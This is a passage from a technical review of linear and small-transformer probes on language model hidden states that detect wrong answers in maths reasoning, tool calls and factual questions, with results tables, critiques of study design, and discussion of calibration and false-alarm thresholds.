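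where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The last column of the table comes from this formula.

| Model | Problems with both right and wrong traces | Cohen's d | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

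For three of the models, the probe seems to detect something about the particular attempt. But an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.69 is far below 0.95, so most of the headline score probably reflects differences between problems. The effect was close to zero for the 14-billion-parameter model. For the DeepSeek model, wrong traces had slightly lower error scores than right ones, but 14 problems are too few to conclude much.

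Qwen2.5-7B provides better evidence that the probe detects errors. The gap between the probe's average scores for wrong and right traces grew from 0.11 at the first step to 0.38 later in the reasoning, as you would expect if the probe responded to mistakes as they happened. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap was largest at the first step, at 0.41, which fits better with the probe responding to the problem's difficulty.

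The probes did much worse outside maths. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, probes trained on maths had an AUROC of 0.54 for the 3B model and 0.55 for the 7B model. New probes trained on ARC reached 0.54 and 0.69 on held-out questions. Probes that detected a general error signal should have transferred better.

### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using an error-detecting probe to correct errors in the 3B and 7B Qwen models, and none helped much. They conclude that the probe's signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it reflects how well the reasoning is going without influencing it. But the four experiments test different things, and two of them have little to do with causation.

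Their second experiment, for instance, used the probe only to choose among finished solutions. They sampled up to 12 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. With 12 samples, the 3B model's accuracy was 62%, compared with 56% for choosing at random and 75% for taking the most common answer. The 7B model's accuracy was 70% with the probe and 72% with random choice. For about 90% of the problems, at least one of the 12 solutions was correct, so better selection could have raised accuracy considerably.

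To choose a solution, the probe only has to rank right solutions above wrong ones for the same problem, and the signal doesn't have to influence anything. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 at this ranking would nearly always have picked a right solution when several were available. The failure is therefore evidence that the probe is a poor detector, which is consistent with the small differences within problems.

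In the third experiment, they asked the model to review its solution and correct any errors. Doing this for every problem lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points. When an oracle triggered a review only for wrong answers, accuracy rose by 1 point. The 3B model had answered 40% of the problems wrongly, so it fixed about one error in 40 even with perfect detection. No probe could detect errors better than the oracle, so this experiment tests the model's ability to revise its work.

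The other two experiments did intervene on hidden states. In the first, they steered the model as it wrote by subtracting α times the hidden state's component along the probe's weight vector. Setting α = 1 removes that component, as Elazar and colleagues did, and a larger α reverses it. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 53% to 56% at best, and fell to 47% at α = 8. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 60% to 64% at α = 8. If they used the 200 evaluation problems, each of these accuracies has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the gains could easily be due to chance.

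The fourth experiment was activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run into another. For problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes didn't, they mixed hidden states from a correct trace into a new attempt:

h′ = (1 − α) h_wrong + α h_correct

| Change to the hidden states | 3B accuracy | 7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replace with states from a correct trace | 35% | 33% |
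| Mix in 30% of the correct state | 52% | 20% |
| Mix in 50% of the correct state | 0% | 7% |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

Yuan and colleagues regard this as their strongest evidence. But a hidden state from another trace contains everything the model was doing at that point, including which word it was writing and which numbers it had just computed, so mixing two states can wreck the text whether or not part of the state encodes an error that matters. It is also hard to explain why a half-and-half mixture would do more damage than full replacement unless the mixing itself causes the damage.

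Subtracting the error direction is a more specific test, and it raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, the largest gain in the paper. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the direction has no influence. However, all the 7B accuracies in the table are consistent with a test of only 15 problems, which would mean the model solved seven instead of five. The experiment is too small to show whether the direction has an influence.

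### Patching reasoning into a direct answer

Patching works much better under other conditions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* transplanted hidden states from step-by-step reasoning into a prompt that asks for just the answer. It tried the state at every token of the reasoning, each time replacing the prompt's last hidden state at the same late layer. Averaged over 25 tasks, 17% of the patches led to the right answer for Llama 3.1 8B and 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

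A linear probe on the patched state predicted which patches would succeed, with an average AUROC on held-out questions of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. Scores on individual tasks ranged from 0.52 to 0.93. On tasks other than the one used for training, the average fell to 0.66 for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen. Transfer was especially weak between arithmetic and other kinds of task.

The researchers then built a direction for each question from the average of its successful states, c⁺, and the average of its failed ones, c⁻:

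d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

They rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point along d, without changing its length, and let the model answer. The table gives average accuracy over the 25 tasks.

| Prompt or change | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Rotate once towards c⁺ | 80% | 82% |
| Rotate once towards d | 85% | 86% |
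| Rotate once towards c⁻ | 9% | 16% |
| Rotate once towards the task's average d | 46% | 50% |
| Rotate towards c⁺ at every generated token | 6% | 6% |

These accuracies do not measure what the models could do unaided, because the researchers used the correct answers to sort the states. If the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", the successful states are the ones that made the model say "yes", so it isn't surprising that their average does the same. This explains the maths results less well. On GSM8K, where a lucky guess is unlikely, the rotation raised Llama's accuracy from 9% to 86%, and the model wrote out short calculations on the way to its answers. Ordinary reasoning does about as well, at 85%, but across all tasks, Llama with the rotation also correctly answered 64% of the questions it got wrong under both prompts.

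Applying the rotation once gave about 80% accuracy, but applying the same rotation at every token gave 6%. So a patch can ruin a model's output even when the states it uses can produce the right answer. This bears on the claim of Yuan and colleagues, because the collapse to 0% in the earlier experiment doesn't show that the patched states had no useful influence.

The choice of direction also matters, because logistic regression can cancel shared noise, so its weights may point in a very different direction from the difference of means. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the median cosine similarity between the probe's weights and a vector almost identical to the difference of means was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. Subtracting the weight vector, as Yuan and colleagues did, would leave most of the difference between the means in place.

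However, averaging the directions over a task removed the whole benefit, even on the questions used to compute the average. If useful directions differ this much between questions, a single error direction for all maths problems is unlikely to correct much. Yuan and colleagues may therefore be right that their direction can't repair reasoning, but their experiments don't show that error-related information in hidden states has no causal role.

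### Three kinds of failed reasoning

What to do about a wrong answer depends on whether the model is unable to solve the problem, might succeed on another attempt, or reasoned correctly until one bad step. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, separated these cases for two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They sampled 144,000 traces from each model on hard maths problems. About 20% of the 4B model's answers and 17% of the 8B model's were wrong.

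They split each wrong trace into steps of at least 400 tokens and cut it off at various points. From each point they let the model continue 8 or 16 times. The share of these continuations, or rollouts, that reached the right answer is an estimate of V_t, the chance of success after step t. They then computed the best chance still to come:

V*_t = the largest of V_t, V_(t+1), …, V_T

where T is the last step. In this invented example, the model continues eight times from each point:

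| Steps written | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful rollouts | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| V_t | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| V*_t | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

Subhnil and colleagues treat a trace as beyond recovery once V*_t is 0.1 or less, so here they would say that step 6 ruined the trace. They test only every second step after the first few, so it could actually have been step 5. All eight rollouts also failed after step 2, but this must have been chance, since three of eight succeeded two steps later. A rule that picks the first step with the lowest success rate would wrongly choose step 2. In their data, the two rules agreed for only 15% of the smaller model's ruined traces and 13% of the larger one's.

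A failure is a capability gap if V*_0 is 0.1 or less, and a near miss if V*_t stays above 0.1 to the end. At 8B, about 53% of the wrong traces were capability gaps, 38% were ruined by one step and 9% were near misses. A capability gap means only that the model almost never succeeded in a handful of attempts, so some of these problems may be solvable with more attempts.

### Which failures a confidence probe misses

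The main probe in this study, which Subhnil and colleagues call the confidence probe, predicts whether the final answer is right. It is a small four-layer transformer, not a linear probe, and it reads the hidden states from two layers of the model at one position per step. For the 8B model, it has about 17 million parameters, while a linear probe on the same input for a single step would have 8,193. The confidence probe's results therefore suggest what a fairly powerful probe can do, and a linear one might do worse.

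At the final step, the confidence probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used 11 features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to count a probe as using information from the hidden states only if it beat the best text baseline by 0.05, and this probe did not. After they regressed out five visible properties, including trace length and problem difficulty, the probe's AUROC dropped to 0.73 for the 4B model and 0.72 for the 8B model.

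The table shows the share of each kind of failure that the probe missed, meaning it rated the wrong answer at least 50% likely to be right.

| Kind of failure | Missed at 4B | Missed at 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Ruined by one step | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

These seemingly poor rates depend heavily on the cutoff. The 8B model was right 83% of the time, so a well-calibrated probe would rarely put the chance of a right answer below 50%. Flagging every answer below 80%, for example, would catch more errors of every kind but also raise more false alarms.

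The ranking of failures by confidence doesn't depend on that cutoff. In the 8B model, a randomly chosen ruined trace had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time. This may be because nearly all continuations after a ruinous step lead to wrong answers, so the model may have settled on one and show little uncertainty. In a near miss, some continuations still reach the right answer, and the hidden states may reflect that uncertainty. If so, the probe is best at catching the failures that another attempt would fix, which are the rarest kind.

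Subhnil and colleagues trained a different probe on the same hidden states, using the success rates of the rollouts for wrong traces as labels. This probe reversed the order, giving the ruined trace the higher score only 40% of the time. Near misses have higher success rates at the end by definition, so the labels push a probe towards this order. The two probes also weighted the steps differently, and only one could look ahead in the trace, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal. Either way, a probe that predicts wrong answers well doesn't necessarily show which ones are worth retrying.

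Subhnil and colleagues also trained a simpler classifier to distinguish problems with capability gaps from problems with ruined traces. On the 8B model's hidden states, it had an AUROC of 0.646, slightly below the 0.666 of the best baseline without hidden states. Its AUROC was 0.721 when they replaced the hidden states with the output of transcoders, separate networks that re-express the model's MLP steps as a very large number of rarely active features. The improvement may come partly from the size of this input, which was 40 times wider than the hidden states, but they didn't test a random encoding of the same width.

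### Finding the step that ruined a trace

To find the ruinous step itself, Subhnil and colleagues trained another small transformer, which they call the pointer probe, on complete traces from the 4B model. It counted as correct if it chose a step within two of the one that the rollouts identified. They compared it with a rule that uses only the number of steps in the trace, L:

predicted step = round(f × (L − 1))

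The rule uses a fraction f, fixed in advance from other traces. With f = 0.75, it predicts step 15 for every 21-step trace. This works fairly well because the ruinous step typically comes 70% to 75% of the way through.

The length rule was correct for 46.9% of the ruined traces, and the pointer probe for 46.3% on average. The probe did not beat the rule in any of 10 training runs. The only probe tested at 8B was trained to predict the rollout success rates. It was correct for about 43% of the ruined traces, compared with 50% for the length rule.

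The hidden states may still contain information about the step. The pointer probe and the length rule disagreed on a third of the traces, and each was right about equally often on those traces. Averaging five pointer probes gave a result 2.6 percentage points above the rule, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 5.0. A second set of five, trained with a different weighting of the failure types, was 1.7 points above the rule, but its interval included zero.

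The data also had problems. The researchers mishandled padding, so the probes read the hidden states up to 512 tokens too early. In about half the traces, the position meant to represent the final step fell in an earlier step. The labels are noisy too, since they come from 4 to 16 rollouts per point. A second set of rollouts covered 815 of the same ruined traces and assigned 84 of them to a different kind of failure. Subhnil and colleagues think the noisy labels are the bigger problem. The misplaced positions seem just as serious for a probe meant to show where something happened, and the researchers did not rerun the experiments with the correct positions.

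For now, continuing the reasoning from several points is a more direct way to locate the error. In a replay of saved rollouts, a search that tested about seven points per trace came within two steps of the labelled step 80% of the time. This figure is too high because the search used the same rollouts that defined the labels. The method also requires several long continuations from each point.

### Errors in tool calls

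Language models also make mistakes when they call tools, which are outside programs such as a calendar or a weather service. A tool call names the function and supplies its arguments, for example get_weather(city="Oslo"). Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, tested linear probes on 18 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each model made 750 calls from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard benchmark. They excluded four models with high error rates from the main analysis. At every fifth layer, they trained a penalised logistic regression on the model's internal representation of the call's last token.

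For most of the remaining 14 models, the AUROC was above 0.80 at most layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. It was about 0.06 higher on average for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with around 8 billion. Among the smaller models, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how well the probes worked.

A probe with an AUROC above 0.80 can still produce many false alarms. When set to catch 90% of the errors, probes on the 8-billion-parameter models also flagged 50% to 60% of the correct calls, and probes on the 70-billion-parameter models flagged about 34%. If 100 out of 1,000 calls were wrong, a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model at that setting would catch 90 of them and raise roughly 300 false alarms.

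Yeats and colleagues sorted the errors into six types, and an ordinary program could catch several of them by checking the call against the tool's specification. These include invalid syntax, missing arguments, arguments of the wrong data type, and invented names of tools or arguments. A probe would be more useful for valid calls with a wrong value, such as the wrong city, and for calls the model didn't need to make. These two types made up 57% of Qwen3-8B's errors.

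They don't report an AUROC for each type, and for most types there were too few errors to estimate one. Instead, they trained probes on three types and tested them on the other three:

| Group | Error types |
|---|---|
| A | Wrong value, missing argument, invalid syntax |
| B | Unnecessary call, invented name, wrong data type |

The AUROC was above 0.75 in both directions for many of the models, and 0.05 to 0.1 higher for large models than for small ones. A second way of grouping the types gave similar results. Yeats and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes detect incorrectness in general.

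The programming language of the tool could explain much of this result. The benchmark contains 600 calls to tools in Python, 100 in Java and 50 in JavaScript, and the models were far worse at the Java and JavaScript calls. Qwen3-8B made 25 errors in the Python calls and 59 in the other 150. A predictor that used only whether the tool was in Python would have an AUROC of about 0.78 for this model. If errors in both groups are concentrated in Java and JavaScript, a probe that detects the language will also appear to transfer from one group to the other.

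Language probably doesn't explain the larger models' advantage. The same calculation gives about 0.79 for watt-tool-70B and 0.77 for Llama-3.3-70B, so the shortcut works no better for them than for Qwen3-8B. Computing the AUROC on Python calls alone would show what the probes detect beyond language, although Qwen3-8B's 25 Python errors are very few to train and test on.

Yeats and colleagues also found that probes worked slightly better on general-purpose models than on models with extra training in tool use. To check this, they compared two models built from the same base. The AUROC was 0.90 to 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.72 to 0.83 for Hermes-3, which has the extra training. But the Llama model got 47% of its calls wrong, and about four-fifths of those errors were arguments of the wrong data type. Its probe may have scored higher because it only had to recognise one common mistake,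 which a program could have caught by checking data types.

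## Measuring what hidden states add to the visible output

A probe can have a high AUROC, say 0.85, and still add nothing to a predictor that already uses the answer's text and token probabilities. This happens if the probe detects only what can be learned from those, such as that the answer is long or that the model assigned it a low probability.

The incremental gain measures the improvement directly:

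gain = AUROC(S + H) − AUROC(S)

Here S is the information available without hidden states, H is the hidden states, and both terms come from predictors tested on the same held-out answers. Comparisons between probes and text classifiers on reasoning traces usually report AUROC(H) alongside AUROC(S) instead. This doesn't measure what hidden states add, because a probe can score lower than an output baseline and still improve it by catching other errors, or score nearly as well and add nothing.

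### Five blocks of visible information

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured the gain from adding hidden states to the visible output for two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on two cybersecurity tasks. In identifier recall, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and writes its identifier from a public catalogue, such as CWE-79 for cross-site scripting. An answer counts as wrong if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist, but a real identifier for the wrong weakness counts as correct, so the labels mark fabrication rather than failed recall. The other task is four-option multiple choice. Qwen got 8% of the recall answers and 18% of the multiple-choice questions wrong, and Llama got 4% and 19% wrong.

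For the output baseline, they sorted everything visible into five blocks. The last column gives each block's AUROC by itself for Qwen.

| Block | Identifier recall | Multiple choice | AUROC, recall / multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer identity | Identifiers in the answer | Chosen letter | 0.983 / 0.488 |
| Surface form | Length, format, number and position of identifiers | Option lengths, shared words | 0.666 / 0.533 |
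| Text content | Full answer | Text of the chosen option | 0.929 / 0.530 |
| Generation signals | Token probabilities, agreement among samples, stated confidence | Probabilities of the four letters, agreement among samples | 0.802 / 0.826 |
| Prompt | Wording and type of prompt | Question and all options | 0.646 / 0.578 |

They took the hidden state 70% of the way through each model. For recall, they averaged it over the identifier tokens, and for multiple choice, they used the hidden state at the answer letter's token.

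### Combining the blocks fairly

Li, Ma and Wang combined the blocks by stacking. They fitted a penalised logistic regression to each block to get one error score per answer, then trained another logistic regression to weight the scores. The baseline combines five scores, and the fused model adds a sixth from a linear probe on the hidden states.

The combining regression has to learn its weights from answers that the block regressions did not train on. With about 1,400 multiple-choice questions in each training set and 3,584 coordinates in Qwen's hidden states, the probe could score nearly perfectly on its own training data, and the combining regression would then give it far too much weight. To prevent this, Li, Ma and Wang computed cross-fitted scores: they split each training set into three parts and scored each part with regressions fitted to the other two. They then refitted each block's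 regression on the whole training set before scoring the test answers.

They used five outer folds, kept all six answers to a recall prompt in the same fold, and repeated the procedure three times.

A badly combined baseline would make the hidden states look more useful than they are. Li, Ma and Wang therefore ran a non-inferiority check to test whether the baseline was at most slightly worse than each of its own blocks. Before seeing the labels, they set the largest acceptable loss at 0.02 AUROC, and they required the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval to stay within that limit. The baseline passed for both models on both tasks. But on multiple choice, Qwen's baseline scored 0.820, slightly below the 0.826 of its generation signals alone. The fused model beat those signals by 0.023, a more cautious estimate of the benefit than the official gain of 0.029.

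The confidence intervals come from recomputing the gain on 20,000 random samples of prompts or questions, drawn with replacement. Both predictors were scored on the same sample each time, so the effect of which questions were drawn largely cancels out. The predictors were not refitted for each sample, so the intervals leave out the variation from using a different training set.

### Gains by task and model

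| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |
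| Llama, multiple choice, full response in the baseline | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 (0.0264 to 0.0515) |

The probes performed best on recall, but that is also where they added least to the visible output. When Li, Ma and Wang turned each of Qwen's identifiers into a separate statement that the identifier exists and probed those statements, the AUROC of the hidden states alone rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain from adding them to the visible output reached only 0.0043.

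A ceiling effect explains part of the contrast between the tasks. Qwen's recall baseline was 0.0111 short of a perfect score, so no probe could have added more than that. As a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, the gains are much more similar: 14% for both models on recall, 16% for Qwen on multiple choice, and 17% for Llama once the baseline includes its full response.

The recall baseline also had an advantage that it would often lack in practice. Li, Ma and Wang split the data by prompt, so the same identifiers appeared in the training and test sets, and a classifier could memorise which ones were fake. They couldn't fully separate the identifiers, because chains of shared prompts and identifiers linked 99% of the answers. As a partial substitute, they divided the identifiers into five sets and labelled each answer using only those from one set, so that no identifier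 affected both training and test labels. Qwen's baseline then fell to 0.809 and the gain rose to 0.0285 (0.0142 to 0.0434). This is a somewhat different prediction task, and the baseline narrowly failed the non-inferiority check. Still, the result suggests that the earlier gain of 0.0016 was small more because identifiers were repeated than because the hidden states contain little extra information.

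The multiple-choice gains depend heavily on what the baseline includes. Without the generation signals, Qwen's baseline dropped to 0.568 and the gain rose to 0.257, even though the fused model's score fell from 0.849 to 0.825. Comparing the probe only with the text would have overstated the gain by a factor of about nine.

Llama's gain shrank by a third when the baseline included the full response, because the original text block contained only the option Llama chose and left out its explanation (a median of 886 characters). Qwen usually replied with a single letter, and its gain barely changed. The classifiers also used only counts of words and character sequences from the text. A language model that processed the meaning of Llama's explanation might detect more of the errors, which would reduce the gain further.

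These results come from two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in one subject area, with hidden states from a layer chosen by one fixed rule. A layer chosen by nested cross-validation might add more. Li, Ma and Wang found that their code had mishandled some of Qwen's token probabilities on the recall task, but rebuilding those features left the gain small, at 0.0028.

### Gains during reasoning

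*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that gains for a model with 2.6 billion parameters were similarly sensitive to the baseline. On synthetic logic questions, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of those tokens. But on 1,164 further questions, where the baseline also included simple features of the question, adding the hidden states raised the AUROC by only about 0.05, with an interval that included zero.

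On GSM8K maths problems, the paper reports a gain of 0.066 (0.021 to 0.112) over the solution's length and token probabilities. This figure is hard to trust, as the paper explains. The probe read each solution only up to the point where the correct number first appeared, so where the text ended depended on the label. Many solutions also counted as wrong because the model reached the 224-token limit. On a fresh set of problems, 60.6% of answers were correct under that limit, compared with 94.2% of the answers that a program could read under a 448-token limit.

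The paper also tested whether the early probe helps to decide which questions to leave unanswered. The probe added no measurable benefit over a baseline that included how well several finished answers to the same question agreed. A probe may therefore be most useful as a substitute for repeated samples when generating them is impractical.

### One pass against ten samples

Semantic entropy, the best-known measure based on repeated samples, is expensive for this reason. You put the same question to the model several times, often ten, and group the answers by meaning. A separate language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, then

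semantic entropy = −Σ p_k log p_k

Suppose you ask a model ten times where a scientist was born, and six answers mean Vienna, three Prague and one Graz. The semantic entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. Semantic entropy doesn't detect confident errors, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times also scores 0.

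Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, estimated that sampling adds 5 to 10 times the computation of a single answer, and trained a linear probe to avoid this. They computed semantic entropy from ten samples for each training question, labeled each value high or low, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state of one ordinary answer. The method needs the ten samples only during training, and it doesn't require knowing the right answers. It also worked, though slightly less well, on the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

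These probes predicted errors about as well as probes trained on correctness when the questions were similar to those used in training. On new datasets, they outperformed the correctness probes by 0.02 to 0.11 AUROC, depending on the model and answer length. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on correctness labels tends to learn which topics the model is weak on in one dataset, while uncertainty is closer to a property of the model itself. They fitted both kinds of probe with scikit-learn's default penalty, which Gao and colleagues found to be a poor choice for some data, so tuning the penalty might change the results. The probes performed worse than semantic entropy itself and the other methods that used ten extra samples.

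In a later study, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes that beat semantic entropy on long answers. The probes score every token as the model writes, so they can flag an invented name, date or citation immediately. Claude 4 Sonnet labeled the items by searching the web for each one, and a human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. Each cell below gives the AUROC, then the share of errors caught when 10% of correct items are wrongly flagged. Perplexity measures how improbable the generated tokens were under the model, and token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens.

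| Answers and Llama model | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, 8B | 0.760 / 36% | 0.742 / 29% | 0.719 / 27% | 0.854 / 59% |
| Long answers, 70B | 0.706 / 30% | 0.712 / 30% | 0.714 / 39% | 0.867 / 65% |
| Trivia, 8B | 0.902 / 75% | 0.938 / 86% | 0.910 / 75% | 0.918 / 76% |
| Trivia, 70B | 0.812 / 50% | 0.842 / 55% | 0.810 / 55% | 0.948 / 86% |

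The results for long answers strongly favor probes, because semantic entropy takes several times more compute and catches far fewer errors. On trivia with the smaller model, however, token entropy did better than the probe, and it needs only one pass and no labels. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes several other single-pass scores and cites work in which answer length alone was surprisingly competitive. Probes save compute only relative to repeated sampling, which is also becoming more efficient. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports a way to estimate semantic entropy equally well with 41% fewer samples on average.

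Obeso and colleagues scored each method separately, so their results don't measure the gain from adding hidden states to the visible output. Another of their experiments suggests that this gain could be small over a strong model that reads only the text. They trained stronger detectors by also fine-tuning the model each one runs on, then had each detector read answers written by other models. Its AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's answers. A second model that only reads the text can therefore detect most of what these detectors find, using one extra pass.

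Broader comparisons have mixed results. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.91 for supervised probes on HaluBench, more than 0.12 higher than a method that checks an answer against repeated samples. On the harder RAGTruth benchmark, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that access to a model's internals raised the best achievable score but did not reliably improve detection.

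### False alarms and the choice of threshold

Even a probe that predicts errors better than the visible output alone may raise too many false alarms to be practical. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a probe catches 80% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 20%. It flags 80 wrong answers and 180 right ones, so fewer than a third of the answers it flags are wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same probe would have the same AUROC but would flag 8 wrong answers and 198 right ones.

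The unflagged answers may matter more than the flagged ones. In the first example, 20 of the 740 unflagged answers are wrong, an error rate of 2.7%, compared with 10% for all answers. This reduction is useful if someone can check the 260 flagged answers, but much less useful if the system withholds them.

You can also estimate what a gain in AUROC is worth. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, then

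share of errors caught = Φ(√2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC) + Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. The probe in the example would have an AUROC of about 0.88. For Qwen on multiple choice, the rise from 0.820 to 0.849 would mean catching 73% of the errors instead of 67% at a false-alarm rate of 20%. Real scores rarely follow such tidy curves, so it is better to measure the catch rate directly at the false-alarm rate you can accept. Li, Ma and Wang did not test thresholds, calibration or cost.

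The right threshold depends on how many answers reviewers can check. If they can check only 50 out of 1,000, they should check the 50 with the highest scores, which requires only that the scores rank the answers well. If they can check as many as they like, the threshold depends on how long a check takes and how much time a missed error wastes. For example, if a check takes 2 minutes and a missed error wastes 40, checking saves time on average whenever the probability of an error exceeds 2/40, or 5%, assuming that the check always finds the error. This rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 5% of the answers given a 5% probability of error are in fact wrong.

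A probe is calibrated if about 30% of the answers to which it gives an error probability of 0.3 are in fact wrong, and likewise for other values. You can test this by sorting held-out answers into groups with similar scores and counting the errors in each. A lightly penalised probe usually fails this test, because its probabilities are too extreme. The standard repair is to take the probe's raw score s = w·h + b and fit

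p = sigmoid(a·s + c)

on labelled answers that played no part in training the probe. If a is positive, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, and only the probabilities change.

A probe can also become miscalibrated when errors become more or less common. If half of the training answers were wrong but only 10% are wrong in use, the odds of an error are 9 times lower, so the probe's odds must be divided by 9. A predicted probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes odds of 4 to 9, or about 0.31. This correction works only if right and wrong answers each look the same to the probe as before and only their proportions have changed. They may look different on a new kind of question, which may be why a threshold set on trivia failed on city questions for Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' Qwen probe.

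Obeso and colleagues tested one of their fine-tuned detectors on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. They had the model stop and decline to answer as soon as any token's score crossed a threshold, and they tried a range of thresholds. Without the detector, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but cutting errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, which they judged too large a loss for practical use.

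## Testing the probe on new datasets and against shortcuts

Most of the AUROCs so far come from test questions in the same dataset as the training questions. In practice, people will also use probes on questions unlike the training data, and how to interpret a good or bad score on those questions depends on how they differ from the training data.

### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example | A good score suggests | A bad score suggests |
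|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Trivia about films, then trivia about rivers | The signal is not just a list of the model's weak subjects | The probe may have learned such a list |
| Task type | Trivia, then arithmetic | Different kinds of error have something in common in the hidden states | Each task has its own signal, or the probe used a shortcut |
| Wording | "Paris is in France", then "Paris is not in Japan" | The probe responds to what the sentence means | The probe detects something that matches the label only in one phrasing |
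| Model | The same questions, but an updated model | The probe's direction survived the change in weights | The direction has moved, or the model now makes different errors |

When a probe fails on new data, you can train a second probe on that data to find out why. The trivia probes failed on maths problems, but a new probe trained on maths problems worked. Yuan and colleagues' maths probe for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model failed on science questions. A new probe trained on those questions also failed, so there was probably little for a linear probe to find.

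### Transfer between ten datasets

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested how well probes transfer between tasks. They graded free-form answers from four open-weight models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on ten datasets covering factual questions, common-sense reasoning, maths and film reviews. They left out refusals, which are easy to spot without a probe.

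They first looked for the best token to probe. If a model writes that the capital of Connecticut is Hartford and then describes the city, only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. They used a language model to find the answer tokens and probed the last one. The table gives AUROCs on TriviaQA, Winobias and maths, with training and test questions from the same dataset. Winobias tests whether gender stereotypes mislead a model about who a pronoun refers to. A logit is the model's raw score for a token before conversion to a probability.

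| Predictor | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit among the answer tokens | 0.75 / 0.53 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.61 / 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 / 0.82 / 0.72 | 0.77 / 0.80 / 0.72 |
| Probe on the last token of the response | 0.71 / 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.81 / 0.86 / 0.82 |
| Probe on the last answer token | 0.85 / 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.93 / 0.95 |

For the transfer test, they took each dataset in turn as the test set, chose the token and layer that worked best for it, and trained probes at that location on each of the other datasets. They scored each probe by the larger of its AUROC and 1 − AUROC, to allow for signals that reverse between datasets. Most scores were above 0.5, but this doesn't show widespread transfer, because a score calculated this way can't fall below 0.5.

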